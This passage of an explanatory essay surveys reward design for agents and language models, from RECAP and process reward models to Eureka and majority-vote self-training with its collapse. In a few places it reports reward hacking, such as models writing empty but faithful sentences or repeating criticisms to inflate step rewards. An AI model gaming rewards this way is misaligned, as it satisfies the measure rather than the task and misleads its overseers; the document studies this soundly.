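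### Labelling actions instead of rewarding them

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its value function on the robot's own attempts, but uses it differently. Its method, RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe, works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. People label each episode as a success or a failure.
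2. The labels determine the reward. Each step costs 1, a successful ending adds nothing, and a failure brings a large penalty.
3. A value function learns to predict the return from each moment, using the actual returns of all episodes so far.
4. The value function gives every recorded action an advantage. If it exceeds a threshold, the training data for that action includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Expert corrections always count as positive.
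5. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, together with their labels. When the robot goes to work, its instructions include the positive label.

Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, 230. In RECAP, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. Under Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, the robot would earn 70 before discounting for the same progress. If it had progressed exactly as predicted, its advantage in RECAP would be 0, but it would still earn 50 under Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, again before discounting.

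Only Ghasemipour and colleagues use the prediction as reward. In RECAP, the reward comes from human labels and elapsed time, and the prediction determines which actions the policy treats as good examples. A bad prediction can still mislabel actions and train the robot to repeat poor ones. But RECAP's value function trains on new human labels in the next round, whereas a frozen predictor keeps its errors throughout practice.

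Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Data from the robot's own practice more than doubled successful completions per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without expert corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

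The researchers also chose the threshold. They usually set it so that about 40% of the recorded attempts counted as positive, but for T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to 10%, because the robot already succeeded often and they wanted it to be faster.

People still had to label outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, treats a reliable check of success as a requirement for robots that retrain on their own experience. In simulation, a program can do this check. The survey's examples include PEAR, which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to control robots entirely in simulation, without demonstrations, and rewards it only for task success.

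### Scoring the steps of a solution

The final answer to a maths problem is easy to check when the correct answer is known, but a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps of a long solution were good. A process reward model scores each step. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) trained one without asking people to grade steps. It had a language model complete a partial solution several times, and used the share of completions that reached the correct answer to measure the quality of the partial solution's last step.

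Training with these step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the harder MATH set, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using the scores to choose among several finished answers raised accuracy further, to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

If each step is rewarded for the success rate it reaches (its level) rather than the increase it produces (its progress), the model can collect more reward by repeating itself. Suppose two of eight completions succeed before a step and six of eight succeed after it. The step's level is 0.75 and its progress is 0.5. Restating the step would add another 0.75 under a reward for level, but 0 under a reward for progress.

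*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) argues for rewarding the progress made by each step, and proposes measuring it with a separate model, called a prover, instead of the model in training. A weak model might fail all eight completions both before and after an excellent step, so its own results would show no progress. A suitable prover might go from one success in eight to five. The prover must not be too strong, because one that solves the problem from any starting point also shows no progress.

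If the estimates were exact, the progress rewards for a complete solution would add up to its outcome, 1 or 0, minus the chance of success at the start. Adding them to the outcome reward would therefore change how credit is spread over the steps, but a correct solution would still always earn more than a wrong one. A trained network only approximates these chances, so if its score replaces the checker's verdict at the end, a correct solution is no longer guaranteed to earn more. Setlur and colleagues report that searching through possible solutions with their progress scores was over 8% more accurate than searching with a model that judged only outcomes, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

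DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, and in 2025 gave three reasons for not using them. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels can be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers.

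*ProcessThinker* (2026) does not use a separate reward model, so it avoids part of DeepSeek's third objection. As a model trains on questions about videos, it completes each of its own partial solutions several times. The method checks the resulting answers and averages the success rates over the steps to produce a process reward. Training with this reward and no separate reward for the final answer gave an average accuracy of 59.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 57.9% when both were used. The process reward still depends on an outside signal, since the correct answers determine which completions count as successes.

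Averaging the success rates themselves can still rank solutions wrongly. A failed solution with success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 after its four steps averages 0.675, which is higher than the 0.55 average of a successful solution with rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The method also takes more computation, because a question with eight solutions of five steps each needs 160 extra completions at four per step.

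*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores the individual steps of language-model agents without training a reward model. It compares a model after reinforcement learning with the reference model from which training began. A large increase in an action's probability suggests that the action has a high advantage. The scores can help to choose between attempts or find where one went wrong, but they reflect whatever the original training rewarded, including anything it rewarded by mistake.

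### Steps that add nothing

In two other experiments from 2026, language models exploited step rewards much as the bicycle agent exploited its bonus. The step scores in both experiments came from a separate judge rather than from the model's own completions.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if it was faithful to a source text and −1 if it wasn't. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information. The paper then added a penalty for sentences that repeat earlier ones.

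In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that evaluates answers earned a process reward when its criticisms resembled those written by people. Late in a long training run, it began repeating the same criticisms. Its process reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The researchers changed the judge's instructions so that it checked for repeated arguments first.

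An agent rewarded for progress instead of levels would earn nothing from such repetitions, provided that the predictor recognised them as repetitions. The predictor may fail to do so. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that process reward models often rely on shallow signs of consistency instead of following the reasoning.

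## Learning the reward function from training results

In the methods so far, a person chose the reward formula, even if some of its inputs came from the agent's own results. An outer process can also change the formula. It trains an agent to maximize one reward function, scores the agent on a fixed measure, and adjusts the reward function for the next round, searching for the one that leads to the best score.

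### A search inside a search

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as an optimization problem modelled on evolution. Evolution selects for offspring, but animals act on hunger, fear and curiosity, which over many generations tended to lead to offspring. In symbols, the best reward function is

r\* = arg max E[F(h)], where h is the life history of an agent that learns from r

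The fixed fitness function F scores h, the history of everything that happens in an agent's lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly. E averages that score over a range of environments, and "arg max" picks the reward function r with the highest average. Producing h requires an inner search, because an agent must spend a lifetime learning from each candidate r.

One of the candidate reward functions rewards the agent whenever its fitness goes up. The best reward function does at least as well as that candidate, and it may do better, even though that candidate already makes the agent try to maximize exactly what the designer measures.

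Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird on a 3 × 3 grid, whose three rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of its world by counting what followed each action, then does whatever the model predicts will bring the most reward. The reward functions in the search had two parts:

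reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. Repeating an action at once gives a second part of 0, while an action that the bird last took 50 steps ago gives 0.98. These are the averages over 200 runs:

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only, the same as fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
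| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that earned reward only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model doesn't remember which corridors the bird has checked and keeps predicting food where the bird found it before. The new worm is always somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck. The best reward function puts almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which keeps the bird moving systematically from corridor to corridor.

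Potential-based shaping wouldn't have solved this problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and this bird gets stuck by following the policy that is best under its faulty model. A bird that remembered where it had looked could have done well with the eating reward alone. The best reward function therefore depends on the agent's limitations as well as the task, and one that suits a forgetful agent may make a better agent waste time.

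A short life is another such limitation. In a second experiment, an agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when it had just opened a box. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty and was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions produced more box-opening, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

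### Curiosity and the noisy television

The novelty term in the bird's reward is a simple form of curiosity. Designers often write a curiosity reward by hand and add it to the task's reward, so that an agent has something to learn from before it first succeeds. In one common version, the agent trains a network to predict what it will observe next and receives a reward equal to the prediction error. The reward for visiting an unfamiliar place is high at first and falls as the agent learns to predict what it will observe there.

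This scheme fails when the agent encounters random noise. If it finds a television showing static, it never gets better at predicting the static, so it can keep earning the same reward by watching it. This is called the noisy-TV problem. The Pokémon agent that stayed beside the animated water had a similar problem.

A learning-progress reward pays for the fall in the error instead of its size:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

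Suppose practice with a lock reduces the agent's prediction error from 8 to 2, while its error on the television stays at 7. A reward based on prediction error is soon higher for the television than for the lock. A reward based on learning progress, the drop in error, totals 6 for the lock and about 0 for the television.

The choice of reward formula can determine whether the agent learns. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several curiosity rewards on a grid where each square shows a pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels. The patterns are fixed in half of the grid and change at random on every visit in the other half. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the fixed patterns was 7.11 with one of two curiosity rewards that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, and 2.94 with the other.

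Progress is hard to measure from single observations, because a prediction can be unusually good or bad by chance. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, therefore train a second network to predict how large the error would have been before the latest update, and subtract the current error from that. They tested the method on a simulated car, measuring how many combinations of position and speed it explored. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers:

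| Curiosity reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, limited to features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Of the three rewards, learning progress performed best with noise but led to the least exploration without it. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between the five runs. It also rewards an agent for learning anything learnable, so the agent could still earn reward by memorizing wallpaper patterns.

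In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) examined how closely objectives like these relate to how people play games. They recorded about 2.1 billion time steps from 26 agent-game pairings, covering three Atari games and Minecraft, and calculated how three objectives correlated with the task reward and with similarity to human play. They defined similarity as the number of simplified screens that both the agent and the human players had reached, divided by the number that either had reached.

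| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Input entropy: how varied the agent's screens were | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain: how much the agent's experience revealed about the game's rules | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment: how much the agent's actions influenced what it saw next | 0.41 | 0.66 |

All three objectives correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Input entropy and information gain also correlated more strongly with human similarity than task reward did, while empowerment correlated about as strongly. This may be partly due to the definition of similarity, which depends on how many screens an agent reaches. The correlations also don't show what would happen if an agent trained hard on one of these objectives. An agent that maximized input entropy might well keep watching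 a television, because the changing images would keep its input entropy high.

### Adjusting a reward by its consequences

Trying 54,000 reward functions one by one is feasible when each has only a few numbers to set. It isn't when the reward function is a neural network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the exhaustive search with gradients. Their agent receives the task reward plus a learned reward, and each round has two updates:

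θ′ = θ + α∇(task return + λ × learned return)

η′ = η + β∇(task return of the policy θ′)

Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to increase both the task reward and the learned reward, which has weight λ. It adjusts the learned reward's parameters η to increase the task reward alone. The step sizes are α and β.

The learned reward affects the task return only by changing the policy, so the second update multiplies the reward's effect on the policy by the policy's effect on the return. Suppose that a small increase in the learned reward for jumping would have raised some policy parameter by 0.2 times that increase, and that a small rise in this parameter increases the task return by 3 times that rise. The product, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, is positive, so the update raises the learned reward for jumping.

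The agents with a learned reward outperformed standard ones on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. However, Zheng and colleagues searched for good settings of the learned reward and reported the best results, while the standard agents kept their default settings. In a second test, they used five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, and did not search for the best settings for each task. The learned reward improved results on four robots and worsened them on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

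They also trained the robots' policies on the learned reward alone. Three of the five did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse, and one did better. The task reward still shaped these policies, but only through its effect on the learned reward.

### Rewards for a whole lifetime

An update that looks only one step ahead can't learn to reward exploration that pays off many episodes later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, therefore chose the reward function that maximizes the total task reward over a lifetime of many episodes:

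J(η) = E[task return over the whole lifetime of an agent that learns from reward η]

Each lifetime starts with a new, random policy and a new task, and only the reward function carries over. The reward function is a network with a memory of everything in the current lifetime, so it can give different rewards for the same action at different times. Because a lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, the researchers calculated the gradient over only a few of them. They used a value function to estimate the remaining return, so errors in its estimates can affect the learned reward.

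In one grid world, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded going straight there. Two hand-written curiosity rewards hindered the agent because they kept encouraging exploration after it had found the goal.

In another, the agent could collect objects A, B and C, and the task rewards for A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward reflected this schedule. A few episodes before each swap, it began to penalize collecting whichever of A and C was still the better one. The policy became less settled, and the agent adapted faster when the swap came. The penalty makes sense only over the agent's whole lifetime, since it works against the task reward at that moment.

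The researchers compared the learned reward with RL², a method that carries over a policy with a memory instead of a reward function. RL² did better when nothing about the agent changed, because it started with a policy for moving around, while an agent with the learned reward had to start from random behaviour. But when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did badly and the learned reward still worked. The learned reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents that used Q-learning, although the researchers had developed it with actor-critic agents. The learned reward favoured reaching certain situations, whatever actions led there. All the experiments used small grid worlds, so they don't establish that such rewards would transfer between realistic tasks.

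### Learning the update rule but keeping the reward

An outer process can also leave the reward unchanged and change how the agent learns from it. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) tried to discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. Google DeepMind published a much larger version in *Nature* in 2025, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *disco rl*.

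In TD learning, people decided that the agent should predict its return, and they wrote the formula that corrects the prediction. DeepMind's DiscoRL replaces that formula with a neural network. The network's inputs include the agent's predictions and the rewards from the environment, and it determines how the policy and the predictions should change. The agent also makes some predictions whose meaning is not assigned in advance but depends on the rule that the outer process finds.

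The process starts with a random rule and a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning with the same rule. The system estimates how well the agents perform, calculates how changing the rule would affect their performance, and adjusts the rule. Some of the predictions with no assigned meaning contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the policy's future choices would be.

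The researchers first developed a rule on 57 Atari games and used it to train new agents in two other collections of games. They then developed a second rule on 103 environments and tested it on games that included NetHack. Across their benchmarks, the discovered rules outperformed or were competitive with the best human-written rules.

DiscoRL therefore learns the update rule and some of its prediction targets, but the goal still comes from the environment's reward. If that reward were CoastRunners' score, a better update rule would probably just help the boat find the lagoon sooner.

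### Language models that rewrite reward code

A learned reward network is hard to read. A language model can write the reward function as ordinary code instead, and revise it after seeing the training results. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did this with GPT-4:

1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 reward functions.
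3. The system trains an agent on each one that runs, and scores the agent with a fixed task measure.
4. The model receives the best reward function, together with a record of how its score and each of its components changed during training.
5. It writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats.

Eureka runs five cycles and repeats them from scratch five times, for up to 400 training runs per task. Its reward functions matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. When the model received only the task scores instead of the full record in step 4, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%, because a score doesn't show which part of the reward function failed.

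Eureka builds only on the best reward function from the previous cycle, so it can discard a poor one that was two edits away from an excellent one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every attempt in a tree. It picks a promising branch and prompts the model to change the reward function's structure, adjust its weights, reuse parts of other successful attempts or try something different.

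They compared it with Eureka and with Revolve, which evolves a population of reward functions. Each method could try 80 reward functions per task on seven simulated robot tasks. A score of 0 means doing as well as an agent trained directly on the task measure, and 1 means matching the experts' reward function:

| Method | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Revolve | 0.67 | 2.03 |
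| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 |

One task, opening a cabinet, inflates these averages. The experts' reward function scored only 0.11 on it and the task measure 0.04, so modest gains count as several times the experts' improvement. Without that task, RF-Agent's average with GPT-4o is about 1.34 and Eureka's about 1.19. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages are about 1.25 and 0.83, so RF-Agent's better search seems to help a weaker model more. Both models date from 2024, and the results don't show how much the search would add with today's much stronger models.

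The task measure for the "ant" robot was forward speed. As in the hungry bird example, this measure was a poor reward to learn from but useful for choosing between reward functions. Agents that trained directly on it reached a speed of 0.14, those with the experts' reward function reached 6.75, and those with RF-Agent's best reward function reached 7.10.

### Mistakes in the outer measure

In all of these systems, people still defined the outer measure used to judge candidate rewards, whether it was worms eaten, a game score or forward speed. A mistake in that measure passes to the reward function and then to the agent. Suppose one candidate reward trains a boat to finish the race with 1,000 points, and another trains it to circle the lagoon and score 1,200. If the outer measure is the game score, the outer process keeps the second reward. Trying more candidates makes the process more likely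 to find a reward that teaches circling well.

The two-level design does make the designer's job easier in one way, because the outer measure only has to rank trained agents, not guide them step by step. A designer could use the boat's finishing position, which would come too rarely for an untrained agent to learn from, and leave the outer process to find a reward that gets the boat round the track. But at least some agents have to finish the race, or the measure can't tell them apart. The design also assumes that the agent can't influence the outer process, a problem covered in a later section.

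Even a reasonable measure of success can leave out part of the request. *VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) lets users describe a task in words or with an annotated picture, and optionally supply a test for success. In one example, the user asks a spacecraft to land along a path drawn in the picture, but the test checks only whether it lands, so a reward function that ignores the path can pass. The researchers also asked 25 people to rate videos of trained agents. When the instructions were pictures, the average rating for following them was only 2.14 out of 5, although the best videos scored much higher.

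Ma and colleagues acknowledged that their fixed measure may not match what people want, and tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's comments. The person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and described what to correct, and GPT-4 revised the reward function. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one trained with the original method but had a safer, more stable gait. When 20 people unfamiliar with the project compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred the slower runner.

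## Rewards from a model's own votes and confidence

In Eureka and its successors, a task measure or a person's comments determined which reward function to keep. Label-free training of language models uses neither. The model answers a question, and a fixed formula computes a reward from how often the model reaches the same answer or how confident it is while writing. People still choose the questions and the formula, but they don't supply the correct answers.

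### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced an early version called test-time reinforcement learning. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
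4. GRPO trains the model on 32 of the responses.

Researchers call this majority voting, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

Zuo and colleagues trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions, without the answers. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. However, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

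Training a model on its own majority votes can make it more accurate than its initial majority vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, report that the most common of 1,024 answers from the untrained 7B model was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (They give the test as AIME 2024, but the trained score matches the one that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) The model votes again at every step, so its labels can improve as the model improves, and training on one problem can help with others.

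A more puzzling result is that the vote on AIME 2024 initially picked the correct answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight responses give

12, 12, 7, 9, 20, 31, 45, 60

The vote picks 12, which is wrong. But the last five answers are also wrong and correctly earn 0, so five of the eight rewards are right. This share rises as the wrong answers become more scattered.

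Zuo and colleagues see these accurate rewards as a reason the method works on hard problems. I think the accuracy explains less than they suggest. In the example, only the two responses that say 12 earn a reward, so GRPO makes 12 more likely and every other answer, including 7, less likely.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote requires short final answers that a program can compare. Confidence doesn't, because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token in any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use this in a method called Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform:

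self-certainty = −(1 / n|V|) Σₜ Σⱼ log(|V| pₜ(j))

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a score of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

Intuitor uses this score as the reward in GRPO instead of a checker's result. A response gets a positive advantage, whatever its answer, if the model was more confident while writing it than while writing the others in its group.

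Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with three different rewards, then tested it on maths and on code:

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
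| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding the model for matching the vote among its own answers worked almost as well in maths as rewarding it for correct answers. Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well in maths but clearly better on code, which was not part of the training.

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, initially produced repetitive text and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training with self-certainty, it scored 71.1%. A gain that large probably comes mostly from learning to write coherent answers.

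### The average push from three votes

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what a vote does in the simplest case. A question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model samples three responses. It gives A with probability p, which depends on a single adjustable number, the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Rewarding an A pushes z up by 1 − p, and rewarding a B pushes it down by p. Averaged over the three responses, with no baseline, the pushes are:

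| Votes | Probability | Push on z |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | p³ | 1 − p |
| Two A, one B | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| One A, two B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| Three B | (1 − p)³ | −p |

Multiply each push by its probability and the two split votes cancel. The unanimous votes leave

average push = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push toward A is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4, regardless of which answer is correct. If A is correct and a checker rewards it, the average push is p(1 − p), which is +0.24 at both values of p.

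Subtracting the group mean gives unanimous groups zero advantage, so the push comes from split votes, which no longer cancel. This push is two-thirds as large as the original, and GRPO's is √2 times as large as the original. All three point in the same direction.

Training a model toward its own more likely answers can produce early gains without any outside information. Suppose a model has 100 two-answer problems and gives the correct answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30. Its accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its more likely answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 70%. If the model instead starts at 60% on only 30 problems and at 40% on the other 70, the same training lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%.

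Collecting more votes doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from sampling error, in which a small sample elects a different answer by chance. Sampling error shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, but the first error remains. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the wrong answer wins the majority about 65% of the time with three responses and about 98% of the time with 101.

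### What repeated voting converges to

He and colleagues prove a theorem about where many rounds of voting lead. They start from an idealized round in which the winning answer stays fixed and training finds the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × (KL divergence from the policy at the start of the round)

The KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, and β sets the penalty for changing it. The solution multiplies the odds of the winning answer by a constant:

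new p/(1 − p) = e^(1/β) × old p/(1 − p)

With β = 1, the constant is about 2.72. An answer that starts at 40%, ahead of several rivals, rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds. The rivals all shrink by the same factor, so a correct answer that started at 30% would fall to about 3.5%.

In practice, training takes only one or a few gradient steps per round, so the odds rule doesn't apply. He and colleagues argue that one step still leaves the winner's probability between its old value and the fully optimized one. This is plausible for small steps, but not guaranteed. A large step can overshoot, a small sample can produce a different winner, and an update for another problem can change the same parameters.

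If the same answer wins every round and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum, the winner's probability converges to 1 and the model ends up giving only that answer. The proof in the appendix uses this condition on the updates, but the theorem as stated requires only that the probability rise in every round. That is too weak, since a probability can rise from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.575 and so on forever without passing 0.60.

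To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. Within 50 steps, the winning answers' share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5%, and the winner never changed. Their main experiments differ more from the theorem's setting, with 8 responses per vote, thousands of problems and, by default, no KL penalty. Without a penalty, one fully optimized round would put all the probability on the winner. So I think the theorem describes the direction of training well, but not its speed.

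The paper sketches a similar argument for most confidence rewards. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because a more likely response doesn't always have higher self-certainty.

### Rise and collapse

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three competitions. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the test scores fell. Like Samuel's checkers program, the model became more consistent with itself but worse at the task.

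He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of responses per vote. With one problem per update, the model collapsed within 20 steps. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per vote and within 220 with 16. With 8 or fewer, it lasted through the whole pass over the data. More votes give a clearer winner, which speeds up convergence. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

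They then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

The kind of failure depended on the reward:

| Reward | What earns more | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the response | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
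| Average log-probability | Likely tokens on average | Repetition |
| Negative average entropy | Little uncertainty per token | Repetition |

Rewarding the probability of a whole response favors short answers because the token probabilities are multiplied together. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this problem but lets a model improve its score by adding predictable text. For example, adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition to a 100-token response can halve its average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, from 0.5 to 0.25.

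He and colleagues found no setting that kept improving, but their claim that the collapse is inevitable goes a little beyond their results. In their tests, self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse during the run, and it stayed stable at every number of responses they tried, though it improved little.

### One problem at a time

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces what the model already prefers. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 randomly chosen problems, with average log-probability as the reward, and tracked the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. In 22 cases, that response stayed right or stayed wrong for all 100 passes, and the model only became more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The outcome mostly depended on whether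 the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

They also trained on six problems where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, and tested on two others. The answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. This shows that reinforcing an error on one problem can still help on another, but the answers to the same two problems had also become right in the earlier experiment, so these problems may have been unusually easy to correct.

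### Few problems, many problems

He et al. trained a model on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result. Training on 32 problems repeated each one 600 times, yet the model drifted only half as far from its starting policy as the one trained on 512.

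This suits TTRL, which trains on small test sets. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised scores on both that competition and AIME 2024, and the training did not collapse.

In one experiment, He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At most one or two votes were right during the early training steps, and none were right after 100 steps. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up.

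Those gains can't have come from correct labels. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems the errors stay local. That would explain why the model didn't get worse, but not why it improved. They cite earlier work that attributes the early gains of such training to learning the right output format, which may also explain the improvement here. Ding points to a 2025 finding that even random rewards can help some base models. A rise in test scores after label-free training is therefore weak evidence that the votes were any good, unless the experiment compares them with random or deliberately wrong rewards.

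### What small models can show

He and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best models of 2026. They can establish that the mechanism exists and that careful tuning doesn't remove it, but a much larger model may not collapse at 1,000 steps or become unstable somewhere between 128 and 512 problems.

It is unclear whether larger models make this training work better or worse. Zuo and colleagues got larger gains with larger models in the same family, up to 32 billion parameters, and argue that larger models produce more accurate votes. But in He and colleagues' longer runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed stable longer than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, and a 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable about 40 steps longer than an 8-billion-parameter one.

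Earlier training seems to matter more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, while the base model from the same family dropped to almost none by step 200. A strong modern model has usually had a lot of such training, so its rewards may stay accurate for much longer. Its majority answer would also be correct more often, so training would reinforce more correct answers. But when a model of any size is confidently wrong, the vote still rewards the wrong answer.

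He and colleagues use the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it will gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, which can't be computed without an answer key.

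### Why more problems can cause collapse

The theorem treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why 512 problems should be more dangerous than 128. Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. Some changes to a network affect only one problem, while others, such as a preference for a certain number or format, move all answers the same way. In Ding's model, the logit of problem i is

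zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The part uᵢ is specific to problem i, v is shared by all N problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. Each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives signal from every problem.

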